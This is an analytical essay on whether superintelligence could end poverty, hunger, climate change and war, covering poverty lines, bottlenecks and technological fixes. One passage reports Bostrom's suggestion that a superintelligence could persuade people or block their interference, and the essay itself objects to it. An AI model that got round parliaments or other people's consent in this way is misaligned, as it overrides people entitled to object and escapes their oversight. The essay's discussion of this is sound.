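# Whether superintelligence could solve poverty, hunger, climate change, ecosystem loss and war, and how to judge whether a new technology is worthwhile

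## The promise, the criticism, and what "solving" a world problem would mean

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, including science, planning and social skill. Some people who write about it or lead companies trying to build it expect it to end or greatly reduce poverty, hunger, climate change, ecosystem loss and war. Critics answer that these problems persist because money, political will or agreement is missing, and that smarter machines do not supply these. Some critics add that a technology that cannot solve such problems is not worth building.

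The definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). It excludes Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, because Deep Blue was good only at chess. It also excludes corporations and the scientific community. They can do things no individual could, but Bostrom did not count them as single intellects, and they do worse than one person at many things, such as holding a conversation. This exclusion matters because large organised groups of experts already work on poverty and climate change, so the promise has to rest on what a superintelligence would add to them.

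### The promises

Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be able to solve almost any problem, or at least to help people with it. He reasoned that it would do research better than any human, and possibly better than all humans together, so it would quickly develop the technologies people can already foresee. These include molecular manufacturing, which builds products from the molecules up. He thought a superintelligence with such technology would be capable of eliminating disease, poverty and environmental destruction. Whether it did so would depend on the goals its makers gave it, and Bostrom spent as much space on how that could go wrong. The makers might build it to serve only themselves, specify its goals badly, or get a world that seems desirable but has permanently lost something essential. He promised less about war, though he listed weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power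 safely and hoped a superintelligence would lower the risk that people use nanotechnology in war or terrorism.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2005) was much less guarded in *The Singularity Is Near*. He predicted that the "singularity", the point at which machines improve themselves too fast for unaided humans to follow, would come in 2045. In *Reinventing Humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) wrote that nanotechnology would let people make almost any physical product on demand, that world hunger and poverty "will be solved", and that pollution "will vanish". In a Q&A about the 2005 book, he responded to the charge that this sounded utopian by calling technology a "double edged sword" and giving the example of a terrorist who engineers a virus. That answer acknowledges the risk of misuse but doesn't address whether cheap production would lead to hungry people being fed, which is the step critics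 doubt most.

In *The Intelligence Age*, Sam Altman (2024), the chief executive of OpenAI, expected superintelligence within "a few thousand days", or perhaps later. He wrote that triumphs such as "fixing the climate", establishing a space colony and discovering all of physics would eventually become commonplace, and he foresaw shared prosperity on a scale that seems unimaginable today. He expected the changes to come incrementally, with upheaval in labour markets, and warned that if companies build too few chips and power plants, nations will fight wars over AI and it will become mostly a tool for the rich. He did not explain how the climate would be fixed, beyond citing near-limitless intelligence and abundant energy.

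The most careful of the four is Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei heads Anthropic, another AI company, and remarked himself that firms like his can sound like propagandists when they talk about benefits. He wrote about "powerful AI", which he defined as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and running in millions of copies. That is a somewhat lower bar than Bostrom's. His confidence drops as he moves away from the laboratory:

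- On disease he was bold, and expected AI to speed up the most important discoveries in biology tenfold or more.
- On food he said AI "could" bring a second Green Revolution, after the great rise in crop yields of the twentieth century.
- On climate he expected research to make cutting emissions far cheaper, and said that technology is not the only obstacle.
- On poverty he was "not as confident". He described a "dream scenario" of 20 percent annual growth in the developing world, half of it from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technologies.
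- On peace he saw "no strong reason to believe" that AI would favour it, since it can help either side in a conflict.

Amodei put income in sub-Saharan Africa at about $2,000 a head and thought the growth in his dream scenario, 20 percent a year, would raise it to China's present level in five to ten years. Growth at that rate multiplies an economy by about 2.5 in five years and by 6.2 in ten. China's level is roughly $12,000, so the region would need about ten years to get near it, and population growth would delay it further. Ecosystem loss is not among the five areas Amodei chose to write about. Bostrom mentions it only in the phrase "environmental destruction," and Kurzweil wrote about pollution, which is a different problem from species loss.

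Critics raise several objections. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's later book, rejects the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, fear that AI will make poverty worse, because it saves labour, which is what poor countries have to sell, and lets a few winners in rich countries take most of the gains. When Altman's essay appeared, Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) contrasted it with the AI of the day, which made things up, behaved unpredictably and cost a lot to run.

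That last complaint is weaker than it was. No public system meets Bostrom's definition as of December 2026, but parts of Amodei's description have come true. Amodei wanted a system that could prove unsolved theorems, and OpenAI, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The strongest models also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, and ending poverty is a very open-ended task.

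### Two questions

The dispute conflates the question of whether a superintelligence could solve these problems with the question of what makes a technology worth having. Answering the first doesn't settle the second. A superintelligence able to end poverty might also carry a serious risk of catastrophe, or cost more than a more ordinary way of ending poverty. A technology that removes only half of a problem at low cost may still be well worth having, unless one holds that a technology must solve everything to have any value.

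After listing the benefits of superintelligence, Bostrom in effect set them aside and argued for building it by comparing dangers. He reasoned that if superintelligence is possible, someone will probably build it eventually. If it comes before advanced nanotechnology, it can help people survive nanotechnology. If it comes after, people have to survive nanotechnology first and then superintelligence. He concluded that the overall risk is smallest if people build superintelligence with great care and as soon as possible. One can doubt that argument, but it doesn't depend on whether superintelligence would lift anyone out of poverty.

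### Finding an answer, carrying it out, being allowed to

Before turning to poverty, Amodei noted that developing a cure is different from ridding the world of the disease. The word "solve" covers both, as well as getting permission.

Malaria, one of his examples, shows that discovery, delivery and permission are separate problems. Scientists found effective drugs long ago, but patients need treatment again with each new infection, so health services have to reach millions of people repeatedly. A vaccine that works after one dose would make that far easier. Better discoveries can therefore make delivery easier, which is a fair point for the optimists. A gene drive, a genetic change that spreads by itself through a wild population, would help even more. Biologists could in principle use one to wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria with one or a few releases, instead of treating people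 one by one. There would be almost no delivery problem left, but getting permission would be much harder, because mosquitoes cross borders and nobody living in their range can opt out.

A superintelligence's clearest advantage would be in finding answers, but it might also help a good deal in carrying them out, through better planning of eradication campaigns and better supply chains. Amodei guessed that perhaps half of the health benefits of powerful AI would reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. Even on that optimistic guess, the other half would arrive later or not at all. It is harder to see how intelligence could supply permission, because governments decide whether to adopt an economic plan and patients decide whether to take a drug they distrust. Bostrom thought a superintelligence could probably persuade people to change their behaviour, or block their interference.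 But a system that got round a parliament in this way would be overriding people who are entitled to object. Amodei ruled this out by assuming an AI that would not want to break laws or harm people, and he doubted that governments would or should hand their economic policy to one. That assumption seems right, but optimists who make it have to accept the delays that come with needing people's consent.

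### A lower number and a finished job

Health workers eliminated smallpox in the 1970s, and because the virus no longer circulates, no further campaign is needed. Polio, in Amodei's account, is down to fewer than 100 cases a year. Despite that enormous reduction, polio is not solved, because cases will come back if the campaign stops. In what follows, solving a problem means bringing it below a stated threshold and keeping it there. Any reduction that stops short of the threshold, however large, is a partial contribution.

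Poverty is more like polio than smallpox, because keeping it away would take work every year. A family that has risen above the poverty line can fall back after a bad harvest or an illness. Climate change is difficult for a different reason. The development economist Lant Pritchett points out in *Why "poverty" at low-bar poverty lines can no longer be the goal* that carbon stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, and that past emissions have already determined much of the amount that will be there in 2050. This accumulated carbon warms the planet, so a technology that halved the world's emissions would slow the build-up but not stop the warming.

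Even a strong word like "eliminate" can hide a modest threshold. Pritchett discusses a calculation by World Bank researchers of the extra emissions needed to "eliminate" extreme poverty, which they defined as a rate of 3 percent or less in every country. In a world of eight billion people, that could leave up to 240 million in extreme poverty. There may be good practical reasons for stopping the calculation at 3 percent.

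### Problems with a measure and problems without one

For some of these problems, governments and international bodies broadly agree on what to measure. The World Bank counts people who live on less than a fixed sum a day. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimates how many people's usual diets provide too little energy. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Experts dispute the data, but they know what would count as an improvement.

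Inequality has no such anchor. In *Before superintelligent AI can solve major challenges* (January 2026), an opinion article for the World Economic Forum, Richard Socher imagines telling a superintelligent AI to grow the economy and solve economic inequality. That instruction leaves open whether the AI should aim for equal incomes or equal opportunities, whether it may leave some inequality as an incentive to invent, and how much growth it may give up. Socher, who runs the AI company you.com, has tried a small version of this. He and his colleagues built a simulated economy in which AI workers and an AI planner learned at the same time, and they told the planner to find tax policies that maximised equality multiplied by productivity.

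The formula builds in a judgment about how much output to trade for equality. If equality is measured from 0 to 1, an economy with equality of 0.5 and output of 100 scores 50, and so does one with equality of 0.8 and output of 62.5. The planner would rate them equally, but many voters would strongly prefer one or the other. Socher worries that the planner could reach a high score while ruining the environment or leaving everyone equally miserable, because its instructions covered neither problem. He proposes a new profession, "reward engineering", to turn human goals into precise instructions. That might catch the oversights, but it would not settle who gets to choose between the two economies. Socher acknowledges this, noting that values differ between nations and among people within one nation.

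Planners met this difficulty long before AI. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called such problems "wicked", meaning that they resist any definite statement and therefore any definite solution. They argued that a society whose members want different things has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity, so people can judge a policy better or worse but not correct or false. They listed ten marks of a wicked problem. The first is that what a planner needs to know about the problem depends on the solution the planner already has in mind. Someone who thinks of poverty as a shortage of income will study wages and cash transfers, while someone who blames weak government will study courts and tax offices, and the two will define the problem differently. Another mark is that nothing in the problem tells planners when to stop,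 so they stop when they run out of time, money or patience. Some later readers think the ten marks overlap and would cut them to four or five. The Nautilus Institute's *Ten Criteria for Wicked Problems* defends the full list as a record of ten separate frustrations that Rittel and Webber had met in their work.

Bostrom answered this kind of worry thirty years after Rittel and Webber and more than twenty before Socher. He suggested that people need not define their goal in full. They could ask the superintelligence to estimate how they would judge the possible outcomes if they had thought for a very long time, with better memories and better minds. This would help where people disagree because they have misunderstood the facts or each other. But Bostrom said a superintelligence can outdo humans on ethical questions only to the extent that those questions have correct answers, and Rittel and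 Webber deny that questions of equity have them. If they are right, two groups could both reflect for a very long time and still want different things, and the superintelligence would have no correct answer by which to choose between them.

The same distinction applies to war. Researchers can count battle deaths, but the count can fall to zero because two sides reached a fair settlement or because one side conquered the other. Bostrom's weapon that safely disarms a nuclear power would end a nuclear standoff, but the disarmed country would probably not consider that a solution.

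Rittel and Webber wrote that it makes no sense to talk about an "optimal solution" to a social problem unless someone first imposes severe qualifications. Agreeing on a threshold is one such qualification. Once governments have settled on a poverty line, the number of people living below it is a matter of fact. The argument is then about where the line should be, and for poverty it has been going on since 1990.

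### The same world at two poverty lines

In that year the World Bank introduced a poverty line of about one dollar a day, derived from the national lines of the poorest countries. Pritchett, then a junior economist at the Bank, recalls in an interview with VoxDev that he objected at once because he thought plenty of people above the line were still poor by any reasonable standard. He has continued to object, and in the Center for Global Development's *Extreme Poverty Is Too Extreme* (2013) he called the definition "absurdly low" and complained that the campaign to "eradicate poverty by 2030" was really only about extreme poverty.

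He and Martina Viarengo now propose keeping the low line and adding a high one. The low line is $2.15 a day in 2017 prices, or $3.00 in 2021 prices, in dollars adjusted to buy the same amount in every country. *Raising the Bar* (Pritchett and Viarengo, 2026) puts the high line at $21.50 in 2017 prices, ten times the low one. Their short article on the same research, also called *Raising the bar*, gives the share of people below each line in several countries.

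| Country | Below $2.15 a day | Below $21.50 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| Indonesia | 2.8% | 97.5% |
| Pakistan | 4.8% | 99.5% |
| Malawi | 70.5% | 99.9% |

At the low line, Indonesia has already passed the "3 percent or less" test and Pakistan is close to it. At the high line, neither has made much progress. In *Who is Not Poor?*, Pritchett (2006) had done the same exercise for the whole world twenty years earlier. Of 6.2 billion people, Pritchett counted 1.3 billion below one dollar a day, 1.6 billion between one and two dollars, and 2.5 billion between two dollars and an upper line. The share of people who were poor was therefore 21, 47 or 87 percent, depending on the line.

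A poverty count is unaffected by any change in the income of someone above the poverty line, a property economists call the focus axiom. If a woman's consumption rises from $2.10 to $2.20 a day and crosses the line, the count drops by one. If it then rises to $6.00, the count doesn't change, though the second gain is 38 times the first. Pritchett and Viarengo observe that the count gives zero weight both to a gain for an Indonesian at the third percentile of the country's distribution and to a gain for a typical Dane with thirty times the consumption. They looked for a line high enough that ignoring gains above it would be tolerable, and tried two tests. One sets the line where people reach an adequate material standard of living. The other sets it where an extra dollar adds so little to well-being that ignoring it does little harm.

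The high line also has a defect. In the table, it makes Pakistan and Malawi look the same, although extreme poverty is about fifteen times as common in Malawi. The two economists propose using both lines and weighting people by how far below the line they are. A standard method is to square each poor person's shortfall, measured as a fraction of the line. With the line at $21.50, someone on $2.15 has a shortfall of 0.9 and counts for 0.81, while someone on $10.75 has a shortfall of 0.5 and counts for 0.25. The poorer person counts more than three times as much, whereas a headcount would treat them alike.

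Pritchett and Viarengo grant that poverty is a political and social construct and that any poverty line, including their $21.50, involves a value judgment. Some of their methods give much higher figures, and they chose this one partly because ten times the $2.15 line is easy to remember. Pritchett notes in *Raise the Bar* that it is also close to the line that would apply in a country like Spain. In *Who is not Poor?*, Pritchett (2003) had already used a different method, averaging the poverty lines that the World Bank's member countries declare, and reached a line about ten times the standard of the day. This agreement may support the number or may only reflect his preference for it, but the case against relying on $2.15 alone does not depend on which explanation is right.

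How much superintelligence would have to do to end poverty depends on which poverty line is used. By the low line, ordinary economic growth has already nearly ended poverty in Indonesia and Pakistan, and most of what remains is in countries like Malawi. By the high line, ending poverty would mean that almost everyone in those three countries lived about as well as people just above the poverty line in Spain. That would take a many-fold rise in consumption for billions of people, and the energy and materials to support it. It is easier to claim that poverty has ended by the low line, and Pritchett and Viarengo worry that such claims make aid seem less urgent for countries where nearly everyone still lives on less than $21.50 a day.

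## When more intelligence helps, and when something else is missing

Lifting people above either poverty line takes money, materials, trained staff and working governments as well as good ideas. How much a superintelligence would add depends on which of these is the bottleneck, the factor whose shortage currently limits progress. Adding more of the others helps little.

Suppose a health ministry runs a vaccination campaign, and vaccinating 100 children takes one hour of planning, two days of a nurse's time and 100 doses. Each week the ministry has 50 hours of planning, 120 nurse-days and 8,000 doses. That is enough planning for 5,000 children, enough nursing for 6,000 and enough vaccine for 8,000. The campaign reaches the smallest of these numbers:

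children vaccinated = 100 × min(P, N/2, D/100)

Here P is hours of planning, N is nurse-days, D is doses, and "min" picks the smallest of the three terms. At first, planning limits the campaign to 5,000 children. If an AI multiplies the planning by a hundred, there is enough planning for 500,000 children but only enough nurse-days for 6,000. The hundredfold increase in planning therefore raises the number of children reached by 20 percent, and a second one would add nothing.

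The result in this example depends heavily on the fixed proportions, and real ministries can partly substitute one input for another. Economists often describe partial substitution with a Cobb-Douglas formula, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If planning has a power of 0.2, a hundred times as much planning multiplies output by 100^0.2, or about 2.5. An AI might also change how much of each input is needed. If it found a way for a nurse to vaccinate 100 children a day instead of 50, the same nurses could reach 12,000, and the campaign would get to 8,000 before the vaccine ran out. Optimists and critics disagree largely about how far such improvements can go, and how fast.

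### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei built his forecasts on the same idea. Economists use "marginal return" to mean the extra output from one more unit of labour or capital. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring pilots. Amodei proposed asking how much more intelligence helps with a given task, and over what period. He listed five things that could hold back a very intelligent system.

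- The physical world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. A cure that needs eight successive experiments of three months each takes two years, however quickly an AI interprets the results.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
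- Some systems are inherently unpredictable. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measurements a hundred times more accurate extend the forecast by less than seven days.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei's examples of technologies that work but that regulation or misplaced fear has held back are nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
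- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy that a computation needs.

Amodei calls only physical laws absolute. He expects intelligence to find more ways around the other limits over time, such as by designing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments or helping to build a bigger particle accelerator, but he accepts that those limits may never disappear completely. His confidence about biology comes from the history of its major discoveries. A small number of researchers made most of them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill mattered more than luck or money. Some discoveries also came much later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. But Amodei doubts that AI could fit a century of biology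 into one year, because too many experiments would have to go right the first time.

The list is sensible, but the importance of its five items varies by problem. In drug development, human constraints come late, during trials and approval. For poverty and climate change, critics think human constraints are almost the whole difficulty.

### The argument that will is missing

The critics' case has three premises:

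1. People already know how to deal with the world's major problems.
2. They fail to do so because they lack the will or cannot coordinate.
3. A machine that tells them what to do supplies neither will nor coordination.

It follows that a superintelligence would leave the problems roughly where they are.

In *Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change* (2026), Alex Friedman, a former chief financial officer of the Gates Foundation, imagines that by 2035 the world has spent $15 trillion on a mind that seems able to solve any problem. When its makers ask how humanity can live longer and more prosperous lives, it tells them to decarbonise the economy immediately. They ask how, and it replies that they have had the roadmap since the early 2020s, at a price of more than $6 trillion of investment a year. It adds that it is only reading them their own research, "in a voice that cost you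 $15 trillion to hear." Friedman concludes that the technology companies have mistaken a "willpower problem" for an information problem, and that the energy they use to build the machine makes climate change worse.

This is effective satire, but Friedman gives the machine the ability to solve any problem and then has it only repeat published findings. He is right that people already know what to do in that they know one way to do it, which costs $6 trillion a year. They may not know whether there is a much cheaper way, and that is the sort of question one would ask a superintelligence. Friedman has better evidence that the will to act is missing. Singapore has a carbon tax and Uruguay runs its grid almost entirely on renewable power, while the United States has done less with access to the same research. But he also admits that American politics makes a carbon tax and a rebuilt grid very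 hard to achieve, so his own remedies need the will that he says is missing.

A failure to coordinate differs from a shortage of will, because it can occur even among people who are entirely willing. Suppose ten countries can each cut pollution at a cost of 3, and each cut gives every one of the ten a benefit of 1. If all of them cut, each ends up 7 better off, with a benefit of 10 minus the cost of 3. But a country that cuts alone ends up 2 worse off, and if the other nine cut, the tenth gains 9 by holding back and only 7 by cutting. All ten governments can understand this and still not cut, so a superintelligence that advised them to cut would be telling them something they already knew.

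*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a chapter in the AI ethics collection *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries* (edited by Flöther, Fay and Hoffmann, 2026), argues that problems like poverty and climate change seem intractable partly because solving them requires coordination. Very many people who habitually follow their short-term interests would have to act differently. Faith in superintelligence is then faith that humans have overlooked solutions that would work, be morally acceptable to everyone, and be achievable within the available time and resources. Such solutions may not exist. The chapter allows that a superintelligence might find a climate solution that is fairly cheap and easy to carry out, but argues that there is a significant chance it would not.

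Moral acceptability to everyone is too strict a condition, since vaccination has had moral opponents from the beginning and has still saved millions of lives. The chapter's more interesting argument is that intelligence may not be a single scale on which more is always better, because bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees are each good at what their own lives require. A machine with every cognitive ability at its maximum might need so much computing time that its answer on climate change came too late. A more limited machine might be quick enough but lack an ability the problem turns out to require. The objection about computing time has little force against Bostrom's definition, which doesn't require maximum ability. But the objection about missing abilities is a fair warning against inferring skill at reforming a tax system from skill at chemistry.

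### What intelligence could do about will and coordination

The ten-country example also shows how intelligence could help. If an invention brings the cost of cutting pollution below 1, every country gains by cutting, whatever the others do, so they need no agreement. A smaller improvement still lowers the penalty a treaty must threaten to make cutting worthwhile. At a cost of 3 the penalty has to be more than 2, but at a cost of 2 it only has to be more than 1. Countries' willingness to act depends partly on the price, which is the basis of Amodei's hope that cheaper technology would make many objections to climate policy irrelevant.

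Designing the treaty, like designing other institutions, is partly an intellectual task. Amodei points to the East Asian economies that grew by about 10 percent a year in the late twentieth century. Their planners chose a few effective policies, such as an industrial policy built on exports, instead of controlling everything. An AI adviser might choose better policies, but governments would still have to agree to adopt them.

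Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, complain that people tend to stop thinking once they have found a bottleneck. For example, when some people predict that superintelligence will cure nearly all diseases, others answer that clinical trials take years, however fast the discoveries come. Kapoor and his colleagues accept this answer, then ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing and how regulators should change. Amodei adds that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months because the vaccines worked so well. Better discoveries would therefore shorten some of what looks like bureaucratic delay.

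Bostrom's definition includes social skill, so a superintelligence would also be an exceptional negotiator. It could search for combinations of concessions that leave every side better off, or act as a go-between to which each side confides limits it would never reveal to the other. This would help most where a good deal exists but nobody has found it. In the ten-country example, everyone can see the deal, but they have no one to enforce it. Persuasion is also more likely to work on some decisions than on others. Amodei observes that individuals usually end up adopting new health and consumer technologies despite loud opposition, while the technologies that stall, like nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions.

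### Whose priorities an obedient AI would serve

A critic can accept all of this and still object that an obedient AI would work on whatever its owners want done. The companies and governments likely to own the strongest systems could already put more money and skilled staff into ending hunger if they chose. A superintelligence would make them better at pursuing their existing priorities, under which these problems persist.

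Earlier technologies provide some support for this. Woodhouse and Sarewitz (2007) asked in *Science policies for reducing societal inequities* whether new technical capacities introduced into an unequal society tend to benefit the rich and powerful disproportionately. They found examples in military and medical research that made the hypothesis plausible, then tried to refute it by looking for kinds of research that reduce inequality. On AI, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) argued in *How AI Fails Us* that pursuing autonomous systems that outperform humans tends to concentrate power and decision-making in an engineering elite. Good intentions at the top may not prevent this. Amodei (2026) repeated his hopes for medicine and growth in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but warned that commercial incentives can drive AI companies into a race to the bottom on safety. The same incentives presumably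 affect which problems the companies work on.

The argument from obedience gives good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would turn to the world's worst problems just because it could. It gives less reason to expect that poor people would get nothing. Owners with no interest in poverty may still sell things that reduce it, as mobile phone companies did in sub-Saharan Africa. And if copies of the system are cheap to run, aid agencies and health ministries can direct some of their own. The argument is strongest where the remedy would hurt the owner's interests. For example, a ruling party that profits from selling import licences is unlikely to ask its AI how to abolish them.

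An AI that did not simply obey might pursue goals that are bad for us. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that greater intelligence requires greater autonomy. On this view, a system able to solve problems that defeat humans must be free to set its own goals. This may confuse the freedom to choose goals with the freedom to choose how to reach them. A chess program finds its own moves, but its programmers fixed the aim of winning. We don't yet know whether anyone can fix the aims of a superintelligence as reliably.

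### Technological fixes

The idea that technology can make up for a lack of will is older than the debate about AI. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965, according to *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018). In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (Weinberg, 1966), he described it as a technology that removes a social problem without requiring people to change their attitudes, or that changes the problem enough to make it easier to resolve. He reasoned that social problems are hard because solving them means persuading many people to behave differently, while a technical project needs far fewer decisions. His example was the Manhattan Project, which was comparatively simple to organise once Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy.

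Weinberg's best example is the intrauterine device (IUD). The contraceptive pill works only if a woman stays motivated every day, whereas the IUD requires her to decide once. It still depends on some motivation, and Weinberg noted that it achieves less in cultures where men prove their manliness by having many children. He also cited the campaigner Ralph Nader's point that safer cars would cut road deaths faster than lessons in careful driving. More provocatively, he credited the hydrogen bomb with doing more for peace than the great religious leaders had.

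Weinberg had a stake in this argument, since he ended by asking the government to put laboratories like his to work on social problems. Some of his forecasts look poor now. He had little doubt that within ten to twenty years huge nuclear plants would be turning seawater into fresh water on many dry coasts. Desalination did spread, but very little of it runs on nuclear power. He was frank about the weaknesses of technological fixes, though, calling them "incomplete and metastable", meaning that they hold for a while and can then fail. He also accepted that they often replace one social problem with another. He wrote that technology "will never replace social engineering", though it can give the social engineer more options and more time.

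Weinberg had no general way to tell in advance which problems would yield to a fix. Daniel Sarewitz and the economist Richard Nelson offered one in *Nature* in 2008. According to Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, they proposed three rules:

1. The technology must itself contain most of the cause and effect that links the problem to its solution.
2. People must be able to judge its effects by criteria that are fairly clear and uncontroversial.
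3. Research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

Vaccines pass all three rules. A dose does nearly everything necessary to prevent the disease, so vaccination works even in the American health system, which Sarewitz and Nelson called "notoriously dysfunctional". The results are also easy to see. Pielke reports in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix* that the United States had almost 58,000 polio cases in one year in the early 1950s and none in 2000, and that measles killed more than 2.6 million people worldwide in 1963 and 95,000 in 2017. The technical core is more than two centuries old and came from folk wisdom and trial and error, before anyone understood why it worked. Pielke adds that success complicates the second rule, because once people no longer see the disease, they have to take the vaccine's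 benefit on trust.

Sarewitz and Nelson's contrasting case is teaching children to read. Weinberg had hoped that very cheap computers would improve elementary teaching without teachers having to improve first. By 2008 computers were cheap, but Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence that reading instruction had become more effective, even over a century. No device could produce the result by itself, because the outcome still depended on the teacher, the child and the classroom. Hill explains in *Three rules for technological fixes* that the best way to teach reading varies with the setting, so researchers have not agreed on a standard method that they could keep improving. The second rule fits this case less neatly, since schools do have reading tests, but no method has produced gains clear enough to settle the debate over how to teach reading.

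Sarewitz and Nelson were advising governments on what human researchers could achieve in the short or medium term. When a problem failed their rules, they expected research to produce basic knowledge, with practical success possible only in the long run. A superintelligence might shorten that wait, and it could plausibly create a technical core where none exists, such as a tutor that could teach any child to read in any classroom. A superintelligence would have more trouble with the second rule where people disagree about what counts as success, as they do over inequality. Even a fix that passes all three rules leaves such disagreements in place. Sarewitz and Nelson, whom Pielke quotes, saw this as an advantage because people can accept a vaccine while keeping "the diversity of values and interests" that blocks other solutions, though it is a disadvantage for anyone who wants to change those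 values.

### Why proving theorems is different from ending hunger

AI has made its most impressive progress in mathematics, including OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture. Proving a theorem needs almost nothing except intelligence and computing power. Software can check a formal proof line by line, so the AI learns quickly whether an attempt has worked, and it can make a million wrong attempts without hurting anyone. But a plan to end hunger in a district has to suit the local soil, roads, markets and politics, and its results come in only after a harvest. If the harvest is bad, people go without food, and it may be hard to tell whether the plan or the rain was to blame.

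Kapoor and colleagues' evidence for a "growing chasm" between checkable and open-ended tasks comes from AI research, which is a useful test because it happens mostly on computers and doesn't depend on growing crops or passing laws. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent, with six days, $3,000 of model use and further credit for experiments. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data and dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of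 rethinking it. Both stopped with more than half of the model budget unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. But a second model, in a different software set-up, failed in much the same ways, and Owen and Bye (2026) reached a similar result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, they asked recent models to find a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had devised, and the best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gains. AI agents do not always do better on work that is easier to check, however. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, Udinmwen (2026) reports OpenAI's own figures, which show that agents completed 46 percent of two- to four-hour research tasks on their own but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks in one area, even though code is usually easier to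 check than a research idea.

This evidence is about the models of 2026, and AI companies have already replaced the ones that Kirgis and colleagues tested. A superintelligence would by definition have better judgment than the best human researchers, so it would not give up after ten hours or mistake a weak result for a finding. It would probably write a far better plan for the hungry district than any ministry could. But someone would still have to pay for the seed, and the superintelligence would have to wait for the harvest to find out whether the plan worked.

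## Poverty and hunger: producing enough and reaching the people who lack it

In 2026, 811 million people live on less than $3.00 a day, according to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026). That is about one person in ten, the same rate as in 2019. The World Bank counts around 2.3 billion people below this line in 1990, and its *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon* puts the rate in 1950 at about 60 percent. Most of the fall since 1990 happened in China and India. China went from a billion extremely poor people in 1990 to almost none by 2015, and India's decline began about a decade after China's.

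Progress has since stalled, partly because China has no extreme poverty left to remove. If the pace of 2000 to 2013 had continued, 243 million fewer people would be poor today. If growth continues at the rates of the past decade, the Bank expects both the number of extremely poor people and the extreme poverty rate to be higher in 2030 than now. It expects 87 percent of the extremely poor to live in sub-Saharan Africa or in places elsewhere affected by conflict or state weakness.

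Recent poverty counts are imprecise. In September, the World Bank (2026) lowered its estimate for 2024 by 22.5 million people, to 824 million, mainly because a new survey in South Asia replaced an extrapolation. That revision is larger than the fall of about 13 million between 2024 and 2026.

Average consumption worldwide rose from $13 to $22 a day between 1990 and 2026, but among the extremely poor it rose only from $1.80 to $1.95. The World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* treats this as evidence that growth is not reaching the poorest. The contrast is partly arithmetic, because people leave the group once they consume more than $3.00 a day, so its average cannot rise far. But this arithmetic does less to explain why the average has fallen over the past decade, when the group was shrinking slowly.

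Hunger is falling slightly. *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026*, published by the World Food Programme and four other UN agencies, estimates that 645 million people were undernourished in 2025, or 7.8 percent of the world's population. That is 14 million fewer than in 2024 and 43 million fewer than in 2022. The estimate is uncertain, and the presenter at a United Nations briefing gave a range of 608 to 696 million. Nutrition Insight's *SOFI 2026* (2026) reports that 309 million of the hungry live in Africa, more than in any other region. According to UNICEF, nearly one person in three cannot afford a healthy diet, which costs more than a diet that only provides enough calories.

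### Why people starve when there is food

If hunger were simply a shortage of food, better seeds and farming methods would be the natural remedy, and a superintelligence could presumably supply them. The economist Amartya Sen (1981), in *Poverty and Famines*, argued that a shortage is only one of many possible causes. His "entitlement approach" traces how each person gets hold of food:

1. A person starts with an endowment, which is whatever they own. For many poor people it is only their ability to work.
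2. They can turn the endowment into other things by producing or trading. Wages, prices, the chance of finding a job, taxes and welfare benefits determine what they can get.
3. All the combinations of goods within their reach make up their entitlement. If none of the combinations includes enough food, they starve, unless someone gives them food.

A person can therefore lose access to food by losing part of the endowment, for example when illness stops them working, or because the same endowment buys less food than before. "Entitlement" here means what the law and the market let someone obtain, not what they deserve.

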